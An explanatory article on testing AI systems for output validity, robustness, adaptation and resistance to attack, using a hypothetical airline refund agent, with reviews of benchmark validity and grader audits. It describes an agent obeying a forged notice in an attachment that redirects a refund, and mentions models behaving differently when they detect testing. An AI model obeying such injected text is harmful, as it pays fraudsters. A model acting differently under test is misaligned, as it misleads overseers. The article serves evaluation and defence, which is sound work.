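# Testing AI systems for valid outputs, adaptation to change and resistance to attack

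## What AI systems are tested for

Testing an AI system means giving it chosen cases, recording what it does and comparing that with what it should have done. Developers test to find faults, and researchers test to compare products. An organisation considering a system tests it to decide whether to use it and how much to let it do without supervision.

In a hypothetical example, an airline uses a refund agent that handles 10,000 cases a month. The agent is a program built around a language model, which is a network trained on large amounts of text to produce text. It reads a passenger's request, looks up the booking, applies the airline's refund rules, and then pays or declines. The airline can let the agent act alone or have an employee review every refund before it is paid. Review adds wages and delays, but without it the agent's mistakes lose the airline money and customers. Tests can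 help the airline choose if they measure the right things.

### Three properties in one refund

Output validity is whether what the system produces, including its actions, is correct and acceptable for the task. Suppose the airline cancels a flight and a passenger asks for her fare back. The rules entitle her to a full refund to the card she paid with if she claims before a deadline. The agent finds the booking, checks the date, refunds the fare to that card and sends her an accurate confirmation, so its output is valid. If the agent had refunded the right sum but put another passenger's address in the confirmation, its output would have been unacceptable even though the refund was correct.

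Now the company that runs the booking database changes its date format from day-month to month-day. The passenger, her request and the rules stay the same, but her flight of 4 May now appears as 05/04. The agent reads this as 5 April and rejects her claim as late. If the airline tested the agent only under the old format, it had no warning of this error. The operating conditions (the users, inputs, rules, tools and environment that a claim about the system covers) no longer match the test. Such a difference between the cases in the test and the cases in use is usually called distribution shift.

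Robustness is how little performance falls when conditions change, and in the airline's case performance fell sharply. Adaptation is how far and how fast performance then recovers through feedback or exploration. For example, a member of staff might send a rejected claim back with a correction, or the agent might check the flight schedule and find that no such flight left on 5 April. If two agents both fail on the first morning, one that recovers within the hour is a smaller problem for the airline than one that keeps rejecting good claims for a month.

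The same booking can also go wrong when the date format hasn't changed. A fraudster with the booking reference writes in the passenger's name and attaches a document laid out like an internal airline notice, which orders that refunds for this flight go to a different card. The agent complies, so the correct refund for a cancelled flight goes to the fraudster. Resistance to attack is whether the system withstands people who try to make it fail. Any test of it starts from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can alter, and how much time and money they have. This fraudster wants money, knows one booking reference, can alter only the message and its attachment, and has an evening to work on it. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack goals that they judge the attacker to have reached within a stated number of attempts.

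A good result on one property is weak evidence about the others. An agent that declined every request would be useless, even though it would defeat the fraudster and behave the same under the new date format.

Some evidence supports measuring these properties separately. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Besides the success rate, it measured whether an agent behaves the same way from run to run, how it copes with altered conditions, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm its failures do. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose, but an overall reliability score built from the first three of these four measures barely changed. The paper also points out that an average success rate can't distinguish an agent that always fails on the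 same tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. The difference would matter to the airline, because it could send a known set of difficult cases to staff but couldn't do that with random failures. Two benchmarks are a narrow base, and the paper deliberately left out attacks, so its results give a reason to measure robustness separately from accuracy but don't show whether more capable models also resist attackers better.

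### The model and the system around it

The model is the trained network, and the system is the model together with its instructions, tools, memory, filters and human users. If the airline used the same model to draft advertisements and to pay refunds, it would have two systems that could fail in very different ways.

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, describes how a weakness in a model can affect a system built on it. A general-purpose model may make up a historical fact, and the same weakness in a customer-service chatbot can produce a made-up refund policy. If the system can also take actions, it may process the wrong refund, claim to have done something it has not done, or exceed its permissions. A model that ranks high on a public leaderboard may still fail in these ways when a company combines it with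 its own data, filters and multi-step procedures.

The system can also be safer than its model. A rule in the payment software that blocks refunds to any card other than the original one would stop the fraudster, however the model responded to his forged notice. If staff check every refund, they are also part of the system, so the airline is choosing between two systems built on one model, the agent alone and the agent with reviewers. A test of the agent alone cannot measure how many bad refunds a tired reviewer would approve.

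For this reason, Singapore AISI advises testers to access the system the way its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory, in an environment isolated enough that tests do not reach live services. For many published results, researchers instead connected the bare model to a harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. The score then measures the model and harness together, and the same model may perform better or worse with the airline's own software.

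Test reports also easily blur capability and risk. Capability is what a model or system can do, while risk is the harm that may follow in a particular use, considering its likelihood and severity. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies security and emerging technology, separates evaluations of a model's outputs from evaluations of what happens when people use them. It cites a January 2024 RAND study on planning biological attacks, in which the participants' own expertise made more difference to their plans than access to a language model did. The models in that study are long out of date, so the finding is no guide to present danger, but the study illustrates the method. The researchers had to observe people with and without the model because its answers alone could not have shown what difference it made.

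In the refund case, the power to change the destination card is a capability. Its risk depends on who can write to the agent, how large a payment the agent may make, and whether the airline can reverse that payment. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, distinguishes capability from propensity, which is what a model tends to do by default. A model may be able to make up a refund policy but rarely do so. The airline needs to know how often this happens, which a test that pushes the model to its limits doesn't measure.

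### Ranking models and making a decision

Most published test results come from benchmarks, which are good for comparing models. Grey and Segerie give the example of MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits from 1998. When one team reported 95 per cent on it and another 98 per cent, the scores could be compared directly because both teams had used the same carefully prepared images. A benchmark used to rank models must be identical for every model, so it cannot cover a particular airline's refund rules.

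An airline choosing a model needs test cases that resemble its own, and it needs to know how well the model performs rather than where it ranks. Even the top-ranked model may pay too many wrong refunds to work unsupervised, or the fifth best may be good enough. A benchmark can help the airline draw up a shortlist, though even this calls for some caution. CSET warns that developers may optimise for the test itself, and that a model may have seen the questions before the test, which artificially raises its score. Testers call the second problem contamination, meaning that test items or their answers were in the model's training data. Both problems raise the question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the property it is meant to measure.

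Military testers have long distinguished between developmental and operational testing. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes how the US Department of the Air Force (DAF) uses them. Developmental testing checks a system against its technical specification, and operational testing then has representative personnel use it in its planned environment. A system that passes developmental testing can still fail operational testing, in which case it goes back to the engineers. The report concludes that this strict sequence breaks down for AI, because deployed models need repeated retraining and therefore repeated testing. Testers still need to know both whether a system meets its specification and whether it does its job when ordinary staff use it.

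A test meant for a decision also needs a pass mark and a grader, which decides whether an output counts as a success. The grader may be an answer key, a program, a person, or a second language model, known as a judge model. Singapore AISI suggests two ways to set a pass mark where no common standard exists. The organisation can list failures that are unacceptable whatever the overall score, such as the airline's agent sending a refund to a stranger's card, then fix and retest the system until they are gone. It can also compare the system with something familiar, such as its previous version or people doing the same work. The second method suits the refund agent well, since human clerks also make mistakes with refunds.

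### Why nobody can test every case

A tester can try all 1,024 settings of a form with ten tick-boxes. The refund agent accepts free text and attachments, so its possible inputs are practically unlimited. That alone would not rule out adequate testing, because engineers test aircraft at selected points and infer what happens in between. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for US government test teams, gives several reasons why such inferences fail for systems that learn from data, and why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

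The outputs of AI systems are unpredictable in practice. Errors do not follow a known statistical pattern, and a language model may give different answers to the same request, so passing a test once does not show that the model will pass even that same test again.

Models can be sensitive to small changes in the input. This is the biggest problem for the usual test method, which assumes that behaviour between two tested points is similar to behaviour at those points. The assumption mostly holds for aircraft, and engineers know from physics to expect exceptions near the speed of sound. For most machine-learning techniques, no theory predicts where behaviour will change suddenly, and failures may be scattered across the whole range of ordinary inputs instead of concentrated at its edges. The Department of Defense therefore wants test teams to measure average and worst-case performance separately.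 Standard sampling may be enough for the average, but testers have to search for the worst case, using each result to choose the next test.

Many models are opaque and have a vast number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. In conventional software, an engineer can read the line that compares two dates and conclude that it treats all dates alike. A large language model's billions of parameters generally have no straightforward meaning that would allow such a conclusion. Formal methods, which prove properties of a program mathematically, can sometimes bound a trained model's worst errors, and the guidebook recommends them as a supplement to testing.

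A model's behaviour depends in complicated ways on its training data. Gaps in the data become weak spots in the model, and without knowing the data, a tester cannot tell where to look for them. The National Academies' committee was certain that deployed models will encounter conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways.

Finally, systems change quickly. A new model version, a reworded instruction or an added tool makes the airline's system slightly different from the one it tested, and somebody has to judge which of the old results still hold.

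The guidebook was written for machine learning in general and leaves most of the problems of generative AI to later editions. The reasons it gives apply at least as strongly to a language-model agent, because the agent's inputs are less constrained than an image classifier's. Grey and Segerie add a logical limit, which is that tests can prove that a capability is present but never that it is absent, however many are run. A thousand failed attempts to trick the refund agent do not prove that nobody can trick it. Testing gives the airline only a sample of the agent's behaviour, from which it can argue how the agent will behave in the cases it will meet.

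### The same properties in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires similar properties of the systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 15* of the Act, reproduced on a European Commission page, requires these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions for use must declare their accuracy levels and the metrics used. The systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", whether these arise in the system or in its environment. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Such attacks include inputs designed to cause mistakes and tampering with training data.

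Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret robustness in the Act as protection against unintentional causes and cybersecurity as protection against deliberate ones. On that reading, the new date format falls under robustness and the forged notice under cybersecurity. The Act's accuracy requirement corresponds roughly to output validity, though it may not cover whether a correct output is also acceptable. The Act has no real counterpart to adaptation. Its nearest passage concerns systems that keep learning after release and treats that learning as a hazard, requiring developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

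Article 15 does not give a figure for an "appropriate" level. Nolte and colleagues also note that the Act does not define "lifecycle" or consistent performance, and that it regulates whole systems while most machine-learning research examines models. Technical standards were meant to supply the detail. The Commission asked for them by 30 April 2025, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment published on 24 July 2026, cites the delay among its reasons for simplifying and postponing parts of the Act.

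Under that amendment, the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III. The National Law Review says these areas include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and gives the previous date as 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by the EU safety legislation listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, the requirements apply from 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the 2027 and 2028 dates. The amendment does not change the wording of Article 15, but it treats high-risk systems that meet certain conditions of the EU's separate Cyber Resilience Act as meeting the article's cybersecurity requirements.

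A refund agent is not among the uses the National Law Review names, and under the amendment, systems used solely for user assistance or convenience, in matters unrelated to safety, are not safety components. Article 15 therefore very probably does not bind the airline, which has to decide for itself what level of each property is appropriate for paying refunds.

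## Turning a decision into a claim that can be tested

The airline cannot directly test whether it should let its refund agent work alone. It first has to work out what would need to be true of the agent for that to be a good idea, and then find test cases and a score that provide evidence of whether it is true. *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* (Smith, 2026) describes a draft in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, likewise recommends that evaluators begin by documenting what they want to measure and how they will use the results. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (ANSI, 2026) describes a later NIST draft, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build tests around their own objectives.

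### Six steps for the refund agent

The airline first states the decision, which is whether to use the agent alone or with reviewers. It needs a fixed standard for judging one agent, rather than a ranking, because it is not choosing between vendors.

The next step is to state the claim on which the decision depends. A usable claim is that the agent, working without review, settles refund cases correctly at least as often as the airline's clerks do. If this is false, the airline keeps the reviewers. "The agent is accurate" is too vague to test because it is unclear what result would refute it. The decision also depends on other claims, such as that the agent withstands attempts at fraud, and each needs its own test. The claim about fraud also needs a threat model.

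The airline then specifies the operating conditions: who sends requests and in which languages, which refund rules apply, how the booking database formats dates, what the agent can look up and pay, and which model and instructions it runs on. It also lists what it is leaving out, perhaps group bookings or days when storms cancel half the flights. The airline needs to test again after a distribution shift, such as the new date format.

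Testers need an explicit definition of the property before they can measure it. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) calls this definition the systematised concept, and distinguishes it from the background concept, the loose idea people have in mind. The airline's loose idea is that the agent should handle refunds properly. An explicit definition might require the right decision under the rules, the right amount paid to the original card, and an accurate confirmation that reveals nobody else's details.

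Awkward cases show whether such a definition is complete. For example, the agent may pass a puzzling claim to a member of staff. If the airline counts referrals as successes, an agent that refers every claim gets a perfect score, but counting them as failures penalises sensible caution. The airline would do better to count referrals separately.

People who will use the system or be affected by it can often supply parts of the definition that its engineers would miss. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes collecting their concerns before anyone picks a metric. In its example, a rail operator is considering software that ranks job applicants. A manager wants to know whether the tool saves staff time or creates rework, and that concern becomes a construct (a property that a test aims to measure) called productivity.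 Worry about staff losing their skills becomes another construct, over-reliance. The evaluators then separate what they can learn from the model's outputs from what they can only observe in the workplace. For the airline, the number of wrongly refused passengers who ring the call centre can only be observed in the workplace.

The airline chooses tasks and a score only at this point. A random sample of recent cases would reproduce the normal mix of easy and hard ones. Rare but costly cases, which a random sample might miss, need a separate set with its own result. The score can be the share of cases that meet every part of the definition. The airline can also count wrong payments and wrong refusals separately, because they harm different people.

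The choice of tasks can undermine a score that looks reasonable. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of one benchmark's airline booking tasks. The refund test could have the same flaw. If the grader checks only that no money left the account, an agent that never replies will pass every case where the right answer is to refuse.

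Last, the airline sets the pass mark before anyone sees a result, because people who have spent months on a project can usually find a reason to accept a near miss. Both of Singapore AISI's ways to set a pass mark suit this claim. The agent must match the clerks' record on comparable cases, judged by the same definition, and a single payment to a stranger's card fails it outright. At the invented volume of 10,000 cases a month, each percentage point of error means 100 mishandled cases. The airline should also decide beforehand how many cases to run and what to do if the result is too close to the pass mark to be conclusive.

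Preregistration means writing such a plan down in advance. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) includes preregistration in its reporting framework, along with the test's goals, constructs and context. The framework is drawn from 52 papers on evaluation practice.

### Whether the test measures the property

The airline could follow all six steps and still end up with a test that measures something other than what was intended. Such a test would lack construct validity, which is separate from the output validity of the refunds. Psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity in 1955 for attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Reasoning and safety in a language model can't be observed directly either.

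*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two common failures in measurement. A measure may cover only part of the property being tested, or it may be affected by something irrelevant, as when fluent or wordy answers get higher scores. Researchers check for these failures by assessing several kinds of validity, which different authors group slightly differently.

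Content validity is the extent to which a test covers all the important parts of the property it is meant to measure. A refund test made up entirely of card payments would lack it if a third of passengers paid with vouchers. Caban cites a study that matched 194,955 benchmark questions to the capabilities listed under the EU's AI Act. Of the coverage relevant to the Act, 61.6 per cent concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2 per cent reliable performance. No question concerned self-replication or evading human oversight. A model could therefore do well on every public benchmark in that collection without being tested for either capability.

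Criterion validity is the extent to which a score agrees with an accepted outside measure of the same thing, including later performance in use. The refund agent's test would have criterion validity if its scores predicted how many of the agent's payments auditors later reversed. Sometimes no accepted measure exists. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) does not assess criterion validity because the field has no gold standard for properties such as a model's awareness of its own situation.

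Convergent validity is agreement between a test and other tests of the same property. Two benchmarks meant to measure social bias in language models, for example, should rank models similarly. A test should also have discriminant validity, which means it agrees less with tests of different properties. A bias benchmark that ranks models almost exactly as a reasoning benchmark does is probably measuring reasoning.

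### How well published benchmarks do

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how the makers of language-model benchmarks handle these matters. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model, checked against human labels on 50 articles, reduced them to 522. Then 29 experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

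For each article, an expert answered a set of questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions its makers drew. The results give little reason to assume that a benchmark measures what its name suggests. Of the articles, 78.2 per cent defined the property they were measuring, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, meaning that the property, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about four benchmarks in ten therefore came with a widely agreed definition of what they measured.

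Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3 per cent took their items solely from easily available data. Bean, Kearns and colleagues illustrate the problem with convenient data using a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on the questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

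Only 16.0 per cent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For the others, a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead reflects a better model or chance in the choice of questions. Just over half (53.4 per cent) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers claimed.

A second expert independently coded only 46 of the review's articles, and average agreement was 0.52 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), so different readers could have produced different individual percentages. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and anything after 2024. These weaknesses are unlikely to change the general picture, since a missing definition or error margin is fairly easy to spot.

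### Same label, different ranking

Reading the articles shows whether a benchmark's makers justified it well, but not how it works in practice. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, examined this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They gave benchmarks with similar stated aims a shared label, such as "reasoning", "bias" or "refusal". They then dropped eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because results depended on the answer format.

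For every pair of the remaining 48, they ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. When no models tie, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give a value near 0.

Capability benchmarks with the same label consistently ranked the models in similar ways, but safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. Within the refusal, safety detection and bias labels, correlations between benchmarks varied widely and were often near zero or negative. A vendor could therefore truthfully call its model the safest on one refusal benchmark while a competitor did the same on another.

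The team checked this against the answers to individual questions. They tested whether a single underlying ability for each model could predict its results on two benchmarks as well as two separate abilities could. One ability predicted results nearly as well as two for capability benchmarks with the same label, but using two improved the predictions more for safety benchmarks with the same label.

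Discriminant validity was also poor in places. Reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as the benchmarks within each group correlated with each other, so the separate labels add little information. The clearest case is BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

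The scoring method also affected the rankings. For any two benchmarks, both using a judge model was a better predictor of similar rankings than sharing a label. A safety score may therefore partly measure how well a model's answers suit a particular kind of grader.

The safety benchmarks may be sound even though they disagree. The researchers chose broad labels, and "safety" may cover several properties. A model can be good at refusing to help with weapons and bad at refusing to insult people, and sound benchmarks that test these separately should then rank it differently. Benchmarks for refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) gave strongly opposed rankings, as their designers would have expected, so the method can detect a real distinction. Whether the safety benchmarks are flawed or measure different things, a safety score is of little use to buyers until they have compared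 the benchmark's questions with the harm they want to avoid.

The study also covered only tasks with a single question and answer, so it provides no direct evidence about agents that hold a conversation and take actions, as the refund agent does.

### A good score and a poor result

Rankings that agree can still fail to predict what happens in use. The best demonstration is a medical experiment led by Andrew Bean, who also led the benchmark review. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people without medical training decide what might be wrong with them and where to seek care.

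Three doctors drafted ten scenarios and agreed unanimously on the right course of action for each, from looking after oneself at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website.

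When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models identified at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average. They identified the right course of action in 56.3 per cent, where guessing would give 20 per cent. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and the control group's odds of identifying a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

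Information was lost at several points in the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, less often than when they had the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out something the model needed. Even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, people often left it out of their final answer.

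Bean, Payne and colleagues then checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted this. They tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with the results of the people using them, and in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the benchmark while its users scored below 20 per cent. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7 per cent of cases, but their results on conditions were unrelated to those of real people across the scenarios.

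The models date from 2024, so the percentages don't indicate how well a current model would do. The participants were also reading about an illness rather than suffering from one. But the experiment does show that a test can measure a model's knowledge accurately and still lack criterion validity for the decision it is meant to inform. That decision rested on a claim about people using a model, so the test had to include people.

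The airline faces a version of this problem. If its testers give the agent tidy case files with the booking reference, date and reason for the claim, they leave out the passenger who forgets to mention that she has already accepted a voucher. Simulated passengers can help the airline find faults early, but the results may differ from those with real people. Caban describes a study in which an agent's success rate on retail tasks moved by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Compared with results from real people, the simulations made agents look better on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Before the airline relies on scores from simulated passengers, it should compare them with results from a smaller trial with real people.

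### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination makes a score an unreliable measure of ability, even when the questions are well chosen, because the score then partly measures memory. Bean, Kearns and colleagues say this is likely even when developers act in good faith, because benchmark questions spread across the internet, where developers collect training data. A score can also become unreliable more slowly, when a whole field spends years trying to raise it and keeps the techniques that happen to suit those questions.

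Neither problem can be detected from the total score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) illustrates this with MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and MMLU-Pro, its harder successor. Models released after June 2024 tended to score higher on MMLU-Pro than models released before November 2023 did on MMLU. The newer models may be more capable, may have already seen the questions, or both. The paper argues that distinguishing these explanations requires results for individual questions.

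One remedy is to write new questions. When researchers tested models on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, performance dropped significantly, which Bean, Kearns and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. Test makers can also have a program generate new variants for each run. The airline can more easily use refund cases that arrived after the developer finished training the model, since these cannot have been in the training data.

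Another remedy is to withhold the questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built with a US government centre. Scale keeps the data out of circulation because, its head of policy said, models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. But a tester who sends withheld questions to a model running on its developer's servers gives the developer a copy, and developers may not want to give testers a proprietary model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents a trial at Google DeepMind that uses cryptographically secure environments for benchmarks of proprietary models.

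A neutral third party can also keep the data. In July 2026 NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme that tests models on sequestered data, which developers cannot access. According to the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), an organisation can submit an original, unpublished dataset with a task, and developers can submit their models. NIST runs the tests and publishes each model's scores with measures of uncertainty. The organisation learns how leading models perform on its own kind of data without running the evaluation itself.

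The programme is still small. It opened with the results of one model and three tests, on quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos. NIST plans to expand to hundreds of tasks but has given no dates for its later phases. Sequestering the data solves only the problem of contamination. NIST's *FAQs* warn that users should not expect a model's results on these tasks to carry over to new data and tasks, so an airline would still need to test the model on refund cases.

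The airline can contaminate its own test even if the test cases are not in the model's training data. If its engineers keep rewording the agent's instructions until the agent passes the sample cases, they have fitted the agent to those cases. They need one set of cases for development and another that they do not open until the final test.

Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently, so their good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

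### What general benchmarks are still good for

Because no organisation can build a full test for every model on the market, it could reasonably use general benchmarks to narrow the field with less work. The evidence largely supports doing this for capabilities. In the study by Desai and colleagues, capability benchmarks with the same label gave consistent results about which models were stronger, including when the team analysed older and newer models separately. A model that does badly on several of these benchmarks is probably weak in general, so the airline can leave it off the shortlist.

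The medical experiment does not count against this use, only against treating a pass on the licensing questions as sufficient. All three models typically reached the pass mark, so the experiment cannot show whether a model that failed would have served people even worse.

A benchmark result is also more trustworthy when the conclusion drawn from it is narrow. Bean, Kearns and colleagues judged GSM8K "generally valid" for performance on school mathematics, despite the contamination, but were more doubtful about conclusions on logical reasoning in general. Smith reports a similar distinction in NIST's draft, according to which automated benchmarks work best for structured tasks with stable, verifiable answers, and less well where people take part or the judgement is subjective. An automated benchmark would therefore suit refund calculations better than conversations with angry passengers.

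Low scores are usually more informative than high ones when the aim is to drop models, because contamination pushes scores up. But a capable model can lose marks by giving the right answer in the wrong format. Bean, Kearns and colleagues found that 21.1 per cent of benchmarks required a structured format such as computer-readable code, which can itself be difficult for models. It is worth checking some failed answers before rejecting a model that does well elsewhere.

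Small gaps between published scores deserve little weight. Reuel and colleagues examined more than 100,000 reported results and found that 96.5 per cent lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. For 98.2 per cent of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than 5 per cent in about half of cases. An airline that shortlists the top three models on a leaderboard may therefore be excluding the fourth because of a difference in test settings. It would be safer to set a minimum score and try every qualifying model on refund cases.

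## Judging whether an output is valid

Once the airline has chosen its test cases, it needs a grader to decide whether the agent handled each one correctly. A grader can pass an invalid output (a false positive), which raises the score, or fail a valid one (a false negative), which lowers it. The score can therefore be wrong even when the cases are well chosen and the agent has never seen them. The audit of ten agent benchmarks that Caban cites found flaws in how seven of them judged outcomes.

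### Answer keys and executed tests

The simplest grader is an answer key. A program compares the output with a stored answer and awards a point if they match. This takes very little computation and always gives the same verdict on the same output. Most of the effort goes into writing questions that have a single right answer and checking that the stored answer is right. In a multiple-choice test, the model doesn't need to write anything, because the program can compare the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, warn that this can overestimate performance by favouring models that suit the question format.

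The airline could use an answer key for refund amounts. A crude comparison would fail the agent for writing the right sum with a currency sign, which is a false negative, but a programmer can fix that in a few minutes. Free text is harder to check. Some programs count the words and phrases it shares with a reference reply, as the ROUGE measure does. El Filali and Bedar object that such scores measure resemblance, not correctness. "Your fare has not been refunded" shares all but one of its words with "Your fare has been refunded".

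An executed test runs the output to see whether it works. This suits computer code, where many different programs can solve the same problem. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems drawn from bugs that programmers reported and fixed in open-source software. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code. The grader applies the change and runs two sets of tests. The first set failed before the original fix and should now pass, which shows that the bug is gone. The second set passed before and should still pass, which shows that the change broke nothing else. The model never sees the tests, and its change must pass all of them.

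Each problem needs a working copy of the software and some computing time. The programmers who made the original repair already wrote the tests, but they wrote them to check that repair, and a different one can be just as good.

### Three audits of published tests

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of the problems it covered.

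In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required a detail that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests requires a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests were too broad and checked for things the description left out. For one such problem, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three, but the description given to the model covers only one. A further 5.1 per cent had various other flaws.

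These percentages apply only to the 138 audited problems, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose those problems because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and a faulty test is one reason a model would keep failing. Still, 59.4 per cent of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16 per cent of the full set is flawed.

Most of these flaws cause false negatives, which lower the score of a model that finds its own solution. A model that remembers the original repair from its training data is affected less, because it may know the hidden detail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. For one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a setting that the tests required but the description omitted, and correctly named the later software version that introduced it. Bad tests had therefore increased the advantage of contaminated models. OpenAI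 stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher judged 200 of them broken. Software engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, five to a task, and judged 249 broken. The other 445 tasks went through only the automatic filter, so the true figure could be higher.

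Some tests in SWE-bench Pro cause false positives because they check too little, so an incomplete repair passes. The engineers named this as the most common issue for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1 per cent. The reviewers also found overly strict tests and vague or misleading descriptions. In a total score, the false positives partly cancel the errors caused by strict tests, and a reader can't tell whether the total is too high or too low. The best models' pass rate rose from 23.3 per cent to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model with the higher score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

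The third audit concerned the answer key for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and it gets one point if the answer is correct. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked them, the organisation released a new version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that the update addressed errors in 42 per cent of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

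When the answer key is wrong, models that solve the problem correctly lose marks. The effect of the update is consistent with this. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the models score higher on the new version but rank in much the same order. The errors therefore hardly affected the ranking, but they understated how much mathematics the models could do, which matters to an airline with a pass mark.

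When the refund agent fails a case, the airline should check whether the test is wrong. It should also check a sample of passes. If it checks only failures, it will correct false negatives but miss every false positive, so its corrections can only raise the score.

### The final state of a database

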